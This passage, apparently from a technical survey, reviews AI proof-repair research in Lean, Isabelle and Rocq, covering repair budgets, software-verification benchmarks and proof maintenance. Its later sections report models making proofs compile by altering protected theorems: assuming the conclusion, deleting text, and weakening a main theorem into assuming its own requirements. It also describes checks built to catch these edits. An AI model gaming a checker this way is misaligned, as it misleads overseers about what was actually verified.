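At the same K, a search with repair takes longer than one without. Deng and colleagues therefore also counted how many theorems each search had proved within various time limits. One repair helped at almost every limit. At K = 8, it raised the share of theorems proved by 0.6 percentage points within 100 seconds and by 2.8 points within 600 seconds. It did worse only at limits of around 50 seconds, where the slower repair model delayed some proofs past the limit.

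Two searches with the same time limit may use very different amounts of time. At K = 1, the search without repair used an average of 30 of its 600 seconds, presumably because it often ran out of accepted tactics to build on. A search with a higher K could have used the remaining time.

At similar mean runtimes, raising K proved slightly more theorems than adding repair. With K = 8 and no repair, the search proved 34.8% of the theorems in an average of 200.5 seconds, while K = 5 with one repair proved 33.5% in 191.6 seconds. With three repairs, K = 5 took longer than K = 8 without repair and still proved fewer theorems. Repair looks better per second at K = 1, where the first repair added 1.9 points for an extra 0.6 seconds. Raising K from 1 to 3 added 13.8 points for 25 seconds, or about 0.5 points per second.

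Deng and colleagues consider mean runtimes misleading because theorems that time out inflate them. If two searches find the same proofs equally quickly, the one that gives up sooner on theorems neither can prove will have the lower mean. The mean is therefore a poor measure of how quickly a method finds proofs, but it is still relevant to the total computing time, which includes failed searches.

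No one has yet compared the best search without repair to the best search with it at each time limit. K = 8 with one repair proved 38.7%, but it took more time than any tested search without repair. Runs without repair at a higher K, such as 12 or 16, are needed to tell whether repair or more sampling is the better use of that time.

The experiments also did not test whether the repair model could suggest useful tactics without seeing the failed one. The repair model is much larger than ReProver and has its own Lean training, so some of the gain may come from adding a second model rather than from the error messages, which produced the gain in Baldur.

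### Which rejected steps the model repaired

The overall repair rate was low. In the run with K = 8 and one repair, Lean rejected 89,634 tactics, and the repair model turned 5,543 of them (6.2%) into tactics that Lean accepted. The rate varied by error type:

| Error | Rejected tactics | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic made no progress | 10,110 | 14.6% |
| Cited theorem did not apply | 1,600 | 13.2% |
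| `rfl` failed | 8,847 | 11.0% |
| Unknown identifier | 7,164 | 5.4% |
| Rewrite failed | 16,141 | 4.7% |
| Lean could not infer a required property | 4,712 | 2.0% |
| Syntax error | 3,731 | 2.0% |
| Type mismatch | 17,839 | 1.8% |
| Unsolved goals or timeout | 2,391 | 0.8% |
| Other | 17,099 | 7.1% |

The 5,543 accepted tactic repairs led to proofs of only 83 theorems that the search had not proved without repair, or about one for every 67 repairs.

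The model seldom repaired type mismatches and failed rewrites, which made up 38% of the rejected tactics, so these errors are the most obvious target for new training data. More examples would help only if the errors have local fixes. A type mismatch may need just a conversion from natural numbers to integers, or it may mean that the model has chosen a lemma about the wrong kind of object. Deng and colleagues think that structural errors like these need a different proof strategy, but a weak repair model could also explain their data. More examples may not be enough, since Li and colleagues' model almost never fixed failures of `linarith` even though these were the most common error in its training data.

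The repair rates suggest using the error type to decide whether to attempt a repair. Type mismatches, syntax errors, failed inferences, and unsolved goals or timeouts together accounted for 32% of the rejected tactics but only 9% of the repaired ones. Sending those states back to the generator or to a planner instead would have avoided nearly a third of the first repair attempts and lost few successful ones. Deng and colleagues did not test such a rule, and the right list of errors would probably change with a better repair model.

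*ProofRepairBench* lets researchers compare repair models directly on 127 challenging problems in Lean, each with an incorrect proof and its error message. Its developers tested several language models with different strategies for generating repairs. They argue that proofs written in one go are rarely free of errors but may be easy to repair. The benchmark measures r, the chance that a repair succeeds. To find out whether repair is worth the compute, researchers would also need to have the same models attempt the same theorems from scratch.

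### Choosing which failed proof to repair

The chance of a successful repair depends heavily on the failed proof. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) tried to repair each of ten failed proofs of the same theorem five times, with up to 32 rounds per try. Some proofs usually needed only a few rounds, while others almost never led to a correct proof. Across nine theorems, the number of rounds varied more between starting proofs than between repeated tries from the same proof.

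Their system uses this as follows:

1. A program tries a few automatic tactics, which prove some easy theorems without a model.
2. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B each write a proof. If both fail, GPT-5-mini compares the two proofs and their errors and picks the more promising one.
3. GPT-5-mini revises that proof. If the revision fails too, it compares the old and new versions and keeps the better one.
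4. After several rejected revisions in a row, both models write new proofs and the process starts again from the better of these.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on theorems from seven Lean projects, whose proofs often depend on local definitions and lemmas. With up to 32 model calls per theorem, its success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the average for the two models with 32 independent attempts each, and it used 21.9% fewer calls. It cost an average of $1.96 per project, compared with $2.43 for GPT-5-mini alone.

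Not all of this gain comes from repair. Combining fresh attempts from the two models did better than either model alone, so that combination is a fairer baseline than their average. On one project, the combination stopped improving at 50% after about 16 calls, while the full system continued to improve. Of the theorems the full system proved, 28% came from automatic tactics, 40% from first drafts and 30% from repairs. Restarts directly produced the remaining 1.5%, although a restart can also supply a better proof to repair.

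Even in successful runs, the comparison step rejected about half of the revisions. This suggests that a loop that always continues from its latest attempt will often discard a better one. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the comparisons with random choices, the success rate fell only from 59.3% to 57.2%, at almost the same cost. Li and colleagues' rating model had a similarly small effect on PutnamBench, raising the number of solved problems from 104 to 110 with 256 attempts. Choosing well matters in principle, but current methods seem only slightly better than chance.

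### Splitting a budget between repairs and fresh attempts

A good way to test repair is to fix the model and the total number of attempts, then vary how many are repairs. *OProver* reports such a test. For a total of B attempts, the system starts B/R separate proofs and gives each up to R rounds, so R = 1 means fresh attempts only.

On four of the five benchmarks, the success rate generally kept rising up to R = 16, the deepest setting tested. On PutnamBench, the hardest, the best depth was about 8. With a budget of 256, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 11.3% of the problems at R = 8 and 10.7% at R = 16, a difference of about four problems. The paper's explanation is that any one chain of repairs on a Putnam problem is unlikely to succeed, so having fewer starting points hurts more than extra rounds help.

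Comparing these results with a version that never used feedback gives a rough idea of how much repair saves:

| Benchmark | 32 fresh attempts (%) | Budget of 8, best split (%) | Budget of 256, best split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 88.4 | 87.5 | 92.8 |
| MathOlympiadBench | 16.5 | 15.5 | 22.0 |
| ProofNet | 25.8 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| ProverBench | 52.0 | 51.3 | 56.9 |
| PutnamBench | 7.0 | 6.4 | 11.3 |

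On all five benchmarks, 8 attempts with repair came within one percentage point of 32 fresh attempts. This nearly fourfold reduction in attempts somewhat overstates the benefit of repair, because the table uses the best split for each benchmark, which nobody would know in advance, and repair prompts are longer than fresh ones. OProver was also trained specifically for this kind of repair.

Claims of much larger savings rest on very little evidence. In *Seed-Prover*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe a "light" setting in which ByteDance's prover makes 8 to 16 attempts and refines each up to 8 to 16 times. They count this as equivalent to 64 to 256 whole proofs. In this setting, the prover solved Problem 2 from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, which otherwise took up to 8,192 attempts. The advantage is therefore 32 to 128 times. *Seed Prover Announcement*, a post on the Lean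 community's forum, describes the setting as at most 8 rounds for each of 8 attempts, which corresponds to an advantage of 128 times.

This result comes from a single problem, and another run of fresh attempts might have succeeded much sooner or later. The count also gives a refinement the same weight as a fresh proof, although the model has to read and summarise its earlier work for a refinement. *Numina-Lean-Agent* reports a similar comparison on one problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, where its agent found a proof after 5 rounds of refinement but failed in 10 independent attempts. Both results show that repair can make a big difference on a hard problem, but we can't estimate a typical saving from either.

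In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue for trying again. Their 32-billion-parameter prover solved 88 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 fresh attempts at each problem. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 at about the same estimated cost, using 184 attempts per problem and two corrections of each attempt. Correction did better at smaller budgets. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 with correction solved 57 problems and Pythagoras-Prover solved 48. Leang and colleagues suggest that correction works less well when the first attempt contains an early logical error, because later corrections often keep the error.

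Their result depends on how they measure cost. When a model writes a token, it refers back to all the tokens before it, so long prompts make every new token more expensive. For a prompt of m tokens and an answer of a tokens, Leang and colleagues estimate this work as

m × a + a(a + 1)/2

By this measure, the two systems did about the same amount of work per problem, 1.85 × 10¹¹ for Pythagoras-Prover and 1.95 × 10¹¹ for Goedel-Prover-V2. But Pythagoras-Prover wrote about 19.2 million tokens per problem and Goedel-Prover-V2 about 11.7 million. The formula leaves out the work a model does for every token regardless of context length, so it overstates how much computation repair takes relative to trying again. The two systems are also different models with different training, and a gap of two problems is too small to show which strategy is better.

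### Why weak and strong models may give different answers

Repair can look good simply because the original generator is weak and offers a limited range of suggestions. ReProver proposes short tactics without reasoning about them first, and its tenth suggestion at a proof state may differ little from its ninth. A second model can then add new suggestions whether or not it correctly diagnoses the error. The first repair fixes most of the simple mistakes, which would explain why later repairs added so little in Deng and colleagues' tests.

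A strong reasoning model can do much more with a failed proof than edit one step, so later rounds can still be useful. Chen and colleagues observed that Seed-Prover sometimes corrected syntax in response to Lean's messages and sometimes changed its whole approach. The strongest evidence comes from AxProverBase, where showing Claude Opus 4.5 its errors helped more than any other component, although each further round helped less.

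Even a strong prover may not be good at repair, though. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B could rarely use Lean's error messages. Seed-Prover, by contrast, was trained on prompts that included failed attempts, summaries of earlier work and compiler feedback.

A stronger model is also more likely to succeed on a fresh attempt. Repair then adds little on easy theorems, as Li and colleagues found on miniF2F. On harder theorems, fresh attempts may keep failing for the same reason, and an error message can give the model new information. The best policy may therefore be to start with a few fresh attempts, repair the most promising failures, and restart when several repairs in a row bring no progress. The number of repairs to allow has to be tested on each model, because the larger equal-budget experiments so far used specialised provers with at most 32 billion parameters.

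## Whether the gains carry over to software projects

Much of the evidence so far comes from competition mathematics, where a problem fits on a page and Lean's libraries already define its concepts. Software proofs are different. One of the tasks in *VeriSoftBench*, taken from a course on compiler verification, is to prove this statement for every command c and all memories s and s′:

```lean
cexec s c s' → star red (c, s) (.SKIP, s')
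```

The theorem relates two definitions of what it means to run a program. If the command c turns the memory s into s′ under the first definition, then a series of small steps does the same under the second, and stops when nothing is left to run (`SKIP`). The project defines `cexec`, `star`, `red` and `SKIP`, as well as commands and memories. A model unfamiliar with the project has to read these definitions, and the ones they rely on, before it can plan a proof.

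On average, a VeriSoftBench theorem and its proof refer directly to about 12 definitions and lemmas from the same project. Counting everything those items depend on raises the number to 38. The corresponding figure is 3 for VERINA, a set of small verified programs, and zero for PutnamBench. The VeriSoftBench project page gives a maximum of 480 for a single theorem, including items from Lean's libraries.

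Software projects also have far more goals than a competition, and the goals keep changing. seL4 has about 70,000 goals, and its history contains twice as many. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries show that models can work at this scale, but an engineer can't tell from a count of successes how often a model will succeed on a new project.

### Results on 23 Lean projects

VeriSoftBench contains 500 theorems from 23 open-source projects in areas such as compilers, type systems, cryptographic protocols and smart contracts. Its developers left out theorems that a standard automatic tactic can prove alone. They tested each model with two kinds of context. The selected context contained the definitions and lemmas from other files that the human proof uses, plus any further definitions these need. The full context contained the whole repository. In both cases, the developers removed the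 proofs of these lemmas, as well as any earlier lemmas in the theorem's own file.

| Model | Selected context | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Every model had eight attempts at each theorem. The three general models could also repair each failed attempt up to three times, using Lean's error messages and the proof state. The paper reports their scores only with repairs, so we can't tell how many theorems they would have proved without them.

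Goedel-Prover's low score on VeriSoftBench suggests that training on mathematics transfers poorly to software. Goedel-Prover and Opus 4.5 performed similarly on PutnamBench when neither used feedback. Goedel-Prover solved 7% of the problems with 32 attempts at each, and Opus 4.5 solved about 5% of a sample with 20 attempts. On VeriSoftBench, however, Opus 4.5 solved more than five times as many theorems as Goedel-Prover. Part of this gap may come from the repairs, which gave Opus 4.5 up to 32 tries per theorem. Goedel-Prover had only eight because the developers regarded it as having its own feedback loop.

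Training on the project itself can work much better, as He and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a model on seL4. However, they had about 26,000 existing proofs to train on, and a new project has almost none.

Theorems that rest on longer chains of definitions tend to be harder to prove. VeriSoftBench reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between the length of a theorem's longest chain and Gemini's success, where −1 would mean that success always falls as the chain grows. The correlation with the number of items a theorem uses directly was much weaker, below 0.19 in size. Chain length still predicted success within individual projects, though less strongly (−0.21). But chain length is far from the whole explanation. Theorems from capless-lean, a project on type systems, depend on an average of 91 project items, and the best model proved 52% of them with selected context. It proved only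 10% of those from lean-mlir, a compiler project where the average is 51.

### The 94% score

Aleph's 94% score on software tasks also comes from VeriSoftBench, but it covers only 100 tasks, so it isn't comparable with Gemini's 41%. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) lists 65% for Gemini and 69% for Aristotle, a rival prover, on the same 100 tasks. Both scores match those on a smaller test set that VeriSoftBench's developers made because Aristotle needs a particular version of Mathlib.

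The smaller set is much easier. In these tests, the provers also saw the statements of all earlier lemmas in the same file, including any that the human proof uses. Such lemmas often contain the main intermediate steps, so they reveal part of the plan. With the full repository, Gemini scored 65% on these 100 tasks, compared with 35% on the 500.

Aleph's 94% is still a large improvement on Gemini's 65%, with 6 failed tasks instead of 35. It is also not far below Aleph's result in mathematics, where it solved 668 of 672 PutnamBench problems, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026). But neither post gives Aleph's budget on the software tasks or a score for all 500, so the result doesn't show how well Aleph would do without the helpful lemmas, or what budget it would need.

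Whole projects are a harder test than separate theorems. *Vero* (2026) is a benchmark of 43 Lean projects based on existing software, each with several modules and a fixed set of specifications. Coding agents have to write the proofs and, in one version of the test, also the code. The best agent fully solved 27 projects but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. A high average score on theorems can hide this kind of failure. If a system proves 94% of a project's theorems, the rest are likely to be the ones that people find hard too.

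### How much the surrounding code helps

Difficulty finding the right lemmas doesn't seem to be the main reason models fail. In VeriSoftBench, giving models selected relevant context instead of the full repository raised scores by at most 8 percentage points, and Goedel-Prover's by only 0.4. Even Gemini failed to prove 59% of the theorems with the selected context.

The comparison understates the difficulty of finding lemmas in practice. For 119 of the tasks, the repository is longer than 200,000 tokens, and some repositories don't fit into a model's context window. For those, the developers included all of the selected context first and filled the remaining space with other material. An engineer's tool couldn't do this, because nobody knows in advance which lemmas a missing proof will use.

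Unselected code can also be useful. In one task about 32-bit integers, the repository contained a matching theorem about 64-bit integers, which used a helper lemma. The model had no such lemma for 32-bit integers, but it could copy the structure.

*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025), an earlier study of two Rocq projects, found a much larger benefit from context. It tested five models on 187 theorems from hs-to-coq, which translates Haskell programs into Rocq, and on the 579 theorems from Verdi that Lu and colleagues had used. Each model had one attempt at each theorem and no feedback. The researchers varied whether the prompt included the part of the file before the theorem, with its proofs, and the statements of the project's definitions and theorems that the human proof depends on. The table gives the percentage of theorems that two of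 the models proved.

| Model and project | File and dependencies | File only | Dependencies only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, hs-to-coq | 51.9 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, hs-to-coq | 45.5 | 38.0 | 40.6 | 31.0 |
| o4-mini, Verdi | 29.7 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Verdi | 28.3 | 27.5 | 18.7 | 7.3 |

On Verdi, adding context nearly quadrupled both scores. The file alone worked about as well as the file with the dependencies, and better than the dependencies alone, even though the dependencies-only prompt included any statements from the file that the human proof needs. The file probably helped because it also contains other lemmas and finished proofs that a model can imitate.

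The human proof of one Verdi theorem uses induction and takes 29 tactics. o4-mini proved it in four by citing the theorem just above it, which states the contrapositive ("if not B, then not A" instead of "if A, then B"). CoqHammer found a similar proof. A prompt built only from the lemmas in the human proof could easily have left out the earlier theorem.

Memorization may explain some of the benefit. Both projects are public, and some of the longer proofs that models wrote for Verdi were identical to the originals. Seeing the start of a familiar file could help a model recall the rest.

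These results also complicate the claim that mathematical training transfers poorly. DeepSeek's prover, trained for Lean, did almost as well as o4-mini in Rocq. It has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, and its size may have helped it keep more general ability.

### Verification conditions from real programs

VeriSoftBench and the Rocq study use theorem statements written by people. In much industrial verification, a tool generates the statements. For example, engineers who verify C code with Frama-C write the specification in comments. Frama-C then translates the program for Why3, which generates the statements to be proved, called verification conditions, and sends them to automated provers.

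Suppose a binary search looks at positions from lo up to, but not including, hi in an array of length n. It reads the array at lo + (hi − lo)/2, rounding down. To show that this read is safe, Why3 would generate a condition like the following:

if 0 ≤ lo < hi ≤ n, then 0 ≤ lo + (hi − lo)/2 < n

When the automated provers fail on a harder condition, engineers add hints to the program. For example, an `assert` states an intermediate fact that the provers prove first and then use. Writing these hints takes a lot of work. One linked-list library verified with Frama-C needed about 600 lines of annotations, nearly as many as the original C code had.

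*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* tests whether language models could replace the hints. The researchers took finished verification projects and deleted the asserts, helper lemmas and instructions to use particular lemmas. On Why3's own examples, this reduced the success rate of its strongest automatic strategy from about 99% to 62%. They then translated the resulting conditions into Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, using about 800 handwritten rules for each language.

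The benchmark contains 600 verification conditions selected from more than 7,500. Half concern algorithms, data structures and verification competitions (the Pearl part). The other half come from C code, including parts of the Linux kernel and the Contiki operating system. Hard cases were chosen deliberately, so Why3's strategy could prove only 22% of the 600. Bugs in the translation may also have made a few conditions impossible to prove.

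| System | Language | One attempt (%) | Eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Lean | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | Lean | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Isabelle | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Minilang model | Isabelle | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| CoqHammer | Rocq | 5.7 | – |
| Sledgehammer | Isabelle | 18.0 | – |

No language model proved nearly as many conditions as Sledgehammer, even though the researchers had chosen mostly conditions that other automated provers couldn't handle. The Minilang model could call Sledgehammer, but in eight attempts it still proved fewer conditions than Sledgehammer alone. Its training on other kinds of proof had apparently not taught it when to leave a goal to the automated provers. Sledgehammer and CoqHammer did best on the C code, where together they proved 27% of the conditions, compared with 11% in the Pearl part.

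Many of the models' failures came from the form of the conditions. Typical competition problems are short, but these machine-generated statements contain an average of 583 basic terms, often deeply nested. More than 24% of the Isabelle proofs had syntax errors such as missing brackets. Over 64% of Goedel-Prover's Lean proofs became repetitive, for instance by renaming existing hypotheses again and again. o4-mini often tried to prove a whole condition in Rocq with a tactic called `why3`, which doesn't exist.

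Combining a model with automated provers works much better when the model is strong. Xu and colleagues report that AoA, using GPT 5.5, later proved 89.2% of the Pearl conditions and 97.7% of the C conditions. The automated provers account for only part of the improvement, because AoA also had a far better model and up to three hours per condition.

General automation may be less useful for the theorems in VeriSoftBench. Automatic tactics made up 51% of the steps in Gemini's successful proofs on VERINA, but 21% on VeriSoftBench. Part of the difference arises because VeriSoftBench excludes theorems that such tactics can prove alone. But large projects often have their own tactics, like seL4's `wp`, and a model has to learn from examples or the project's files when to use them.

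### Proofs that break when a project changes

None of these benchmarks tests proof maintenance. VeriSoftBench takes its theorems from fixed versions of the projects, and the models never see a proof that used to work but has since broken. Such proofs are common in real projects. For example, hs-to-coq relies on a version of Rocq from April 2019, and most of its code no longer works on later versions, so Bayazıt and colleagues had to run their tests on the old version.

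A proof can break even if nobody has changed it or its theorem. For example, a Lean proof might call `simp`, which simplifies the goal using many library lemmas, and then `rw`, which rewrites one exact expression. If someone adds a new simplification lemma to the library, `simp` may change that expression, and `rw` will then fail. Baanen and colleagues describe an automatic check in Mathlib that warns against using a rigid tactic like `rw` after a flexible one like `simp`. Another check requires authors to mark which part of a proof handles which goal, so that a later failure affects one identifiable branch and not the whole proof. Both checks make proofs easier to repair later.

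The best evidence on AI maintenance comes from *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), which describes an archive of 211 Lean projects, with 3.2 million lines of code in total, maintained by AI agents. When a new version of Lean or Mathlib appears, a program rebuilds the archive, sends each broken project to a repair agent, and combines the agents' patches for review. The table shows how many projects stopped compiling at each upgrade.

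| Upgrade to Lean version | Projects | Stopped compiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 (75%) |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 (64%) |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 (70%) |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 (13%) |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 (2%) |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 (51%) |

In the last upgrade, the repair agents had 97 projects to fix. After their first round of work, the archive still needed changes to bring the repaired projects together, including updates to shared interfaces. The whole archive then compiled and passed its other checks, which include a ban on unapproved axioms. This success doesn't mean that each agent repaired its project independently, or that the patches were as good as a maintainer's.

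The counts are also a poor measure of difficulty, since a project counts as broken whether it has one renamed lemma or hundreds of failed proofs. And Lean Pool consists mainly of mathematics. A library upgrade normally doesn't change what a theorem means, but a change to a program or its specification may change what has to be proved.

Researchers could test that harder case by taking two successive versions of a verified program from a project's history and asking a model to prove the theorems in the new one. In one condition, the model would get the old proof and a record of the changes as well as the new version. In the other, it would get only the new version. With the same budget for both, the difference in results would show how much the old proof and the record help. seL4 could supply many examples, and symbolic tools like Ringer's would provide a baseline for the changes they support.

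Frequent change also affects which kind of help is worth building. A model fine-tuned on a project learns its current names and may keep using them after someone changes them, much as the Gemini models kept importing parts of old Mathlib versions. Context taken from the current files doesn't have this problem. Minilang proofs should often avoid it too, because Sledgehammer selects its own lemmas. But if the new code contains a different loop, the old proof may depend on a property that no longer holds, and the repairer has to find another property that does.

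## When a proof that compiles is not a valid repair

A model that can edit a whole file doesn't have to repair a proof to make the error go away. It can change the theorem instead. In the earlier example, Lean rejected `rfl` as a proof of 0 + n = n. It accepts this version:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) (h : 0 + n = n) : 0 + n = n := by
  exact h
```

The theorem now assumes its own conclusion, under the name `h`, and the proof cites that assumption. Lean correctly accepts it, because "if 0 + n = n, then 0 + n = n" is true. The model could also have changed the claim to n + 0 = n, which `rfl` proves. In both cases the theorem keeps its name and the file compiles. Another proof that uses `zero_plus` might now fail, but if no other proof uses it, no error message will reveal the change.

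A model can also change a definition, or delete a neighbouring theorem that it can't prove. The kernel checks only the file it receives and has no record of what the file was supposed to prove. Ordinary program repair has a similar problem, because a patch can pass every test without fixing the bug. Better tests can catch some of those patches, but a better kernel wouldn't catch an altered theorem, because its proof is valid, so someone has to compare the new file with the old one.

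### Checking what the model changed

Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, describe a repair system for Isabelle that makes this comparison automatically. For each task, the developer writes a contract that marks which text the model may change. If R is the project before the repair, R′ the project after it and C the contract, the rule is

Accept(R, R′, C) = Build(R′) and Conforms(R, R′, C)

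Isabelle decides whether R′ builds, and a separate program decides whether the changes conform. For a task that involves only a proof, they conform if:

- everything outside the marked region is identical, byte for byte
- the target theorem's name is still there
- the project contains no forbidden commands, such as `sorry` or one that adds axioms

The program rejects even harmless reformatting outside the region, because an exact rule is easier to check than a judgement about which changes are minor.

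Woodcock and colleagues tested this on twelve failed proofs from four Isabelle projects they maintain. Six were real failures from the projects' histories, and the researchers made each of the other six by deleting a working proof. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task three times under each of five workflows, 180 runs in all. A run ended as soon as Isabelle accepted a result.

| What the model could edit | Attempts per run | First error message | Valid repairs (of 36) | Accepted by Isabelle, but broke the contract |
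|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 1 | Withheld | 22 | 0 |
| Whole file | 1 | Shown | 24 | 0 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | Shown | 31 | 3 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | Withheld | 32 | 3 |
| Proof body only | Up to 4 | Shown | 29 | 0 |

Six (4.2%) of the 144 final results that Isabelle accepted had altered protected text. In one, the model added the conclusion as an assumption, as in the Lean example. In the other five, it deleted protected text around the proof. All six came from two tasks, one of which no workflow repaired properly. This suggests that improper edits are most likely when a proper repair is hard, but six cases are too few to be sure, and the rate could be very different for other models and projects.

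When the model could return only a proof body, it could not alter the theorem, and it never broke the contract. It made 29 valid repairs, compared with 31 in the matching whole-file workflow, and used about 13% more tokens. If Woodcock and colleagues had counted every result that Isabelle accepted, the whole-file workflow would have scored 34, and its lead would have been overstated as five repairs instead of two.

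Some repairs need a new helper lemma or import, which a model can't add if it may edit only the proof body. Woodcock and colleagues recommend limiting edits to the proof body by default and allowing wider edits when a task requires them.

### Comparing meanings instead of text

A byte-for-byte comparison is stricter than necessary in some ways, but if it covers only the theorem's own text, it can miss a change to a definition or notation elsewhere that alters the theorem's meaning. Several Lean tools therefore compare statements after Lean has elaborated them.

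*FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for formalising large bodies of mathematics, records a hash (a short fingerprint) of every existing statement before an agent starts. If any hash has changed when the agent stops, the system rejects the work and requires the agent to restore the original. *ProofPatch* (2026) also tracks the definitions behind a statement, so changing a definition affects every theorem that uses it, but changing the formatting has no effect. In 344 runs with a language model agent, it accepted no changes to protected statements.

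Lean has an official tool for this, called comparator. A trusted person writes a file with the theorem statements and `sorry` in place of each proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorems and all the definitions they use match that file exactly, and that the proofs use only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

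### A project that drifted from its task

Improper changes are harder to notice when they build up over many edits. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026), also by Woodcock and colleagues, describes a project to verify the controller of two connected water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the controller adjusts the pump at regular intervals. The project had to prove four requirements:

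- Neither tank overflows.
- The water settles near its target level within a set time.
- It stays there while the target is unchanged.
- The system performs acceptably for enough of the time.

The project began with nine Isabelle files and ten unfinished proofs. ChatGPT suggested proofs and lemmas, Isabelle checked them, and the developer chose which version to continue from. The archive contains 59 substantially different versions, 23 stable and 36 broken. By the end, the project had sixteen files and about 6,250 lines, and Isabelle accepted all of it without `sorry` or added axioms.

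Woodcock and colleagues then compared the result with the original outline and found that 16 of its 100 named definitions and theorems had changed in meaning. Some changes were necessary, such as defining a term that the outline had left open. Others weakened the result. For example, the original safety requirement was that the water level stay below a tank's capacity, but the new one also allowed a full tank, which leaves no margin for measurement error.

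The worst change was to the main theorem. In outline, it was meant to say:

if the controller runs with suitable parameters, then safety, settling, tracking and availability all hold

The final version said:

if the parameters are suitable, and settling, tracking and availability hold, then safety, settling, tracking and availability all hold

Three of the four requirements had become assumptions, but the theorem was still named `double_tank_end_to_end_assurance`. Anyone who read only the name and saw that Isabelle accepted the proof would have thought the controller was fully verified.

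This case shows how a series of reasonable-looking edits can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. The model was not simply cheating, since a person approved each version and no contract was in force. One limitation is that Woodcock and colleagues classified the 16 changes themselves.

Woodcock and colleagues then rebuilt the project from the original nine files, reusing mathematics from the larger version. Each of the ten steps had its own contract, and any change to a definition or statement needed explicit permission. All ten proofs succeeded. The main theorem no longer assumes the requirements directly, but it does assume that the system's behaviour over time satisfies a list of conditions, some of which concern safety and tracking. Nobody has yet proved that the controller and tanks always behave that way. This is a substantial part of the original task, and they recorded it as a separate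 unproved theorem.

### Statements that were wrong from the start

Protecting a statement is useful only if the statement expresses what people meant. The Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives a simple example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. No model, however good, could find a valid proof of this statement, so the repair loop should report that it is false and let a person correct it.

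A faulty statement can also make a false claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a model that had to formalise the deliberately wrong claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows from that assumption, including the false claim.

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen et al., 2026) tested whether language models can find such faults in real projects. It contains 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, each with the mathematical text it is meant to express and the definitions it depends on. Of these, 110 did not match their text. That isn't the usual rate of error, because Qiu and colleagues found many of the cases by searching project histories for corrections. The most common fault, in 48 statements, was a wrong assumption or range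 of application.

One of the statements concerned a random process in which each step averages zero, given everything known before it. A small indexing mistake made the Lean version also require that the value of each step be known beforehand. A value that is already known and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to processes that never move.

The most accurate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, correctly classified 82.7% of the 197 statements. It flagged 81% of the faulty ones, and 88% of the statements it flagged were faulty. With a more structured prompt, it flagged 93% of the faulty statements, but only 72% of those it flagged were faulty. These scores may be somewhat too high, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the initial labels and a person reviewed only the uncertain ones. A model reviewer could still usefully select statements for a person to read, but it isn't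 reliable enough to replace that person.

### The Xena Project's four tests

The Xena Project proposes four questions to ask before trusting Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies them to the 26 Lean files behind its own website:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
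4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but the website had to correct 13 claims that went further than the files did.

The same thing can happen with important results. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 of the theorems in its October 2026 release of mathematics papers. According to the Xena Project, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions.

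The fourth question became more pressing in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, but it was invalid. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of data type, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and hence any statement. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

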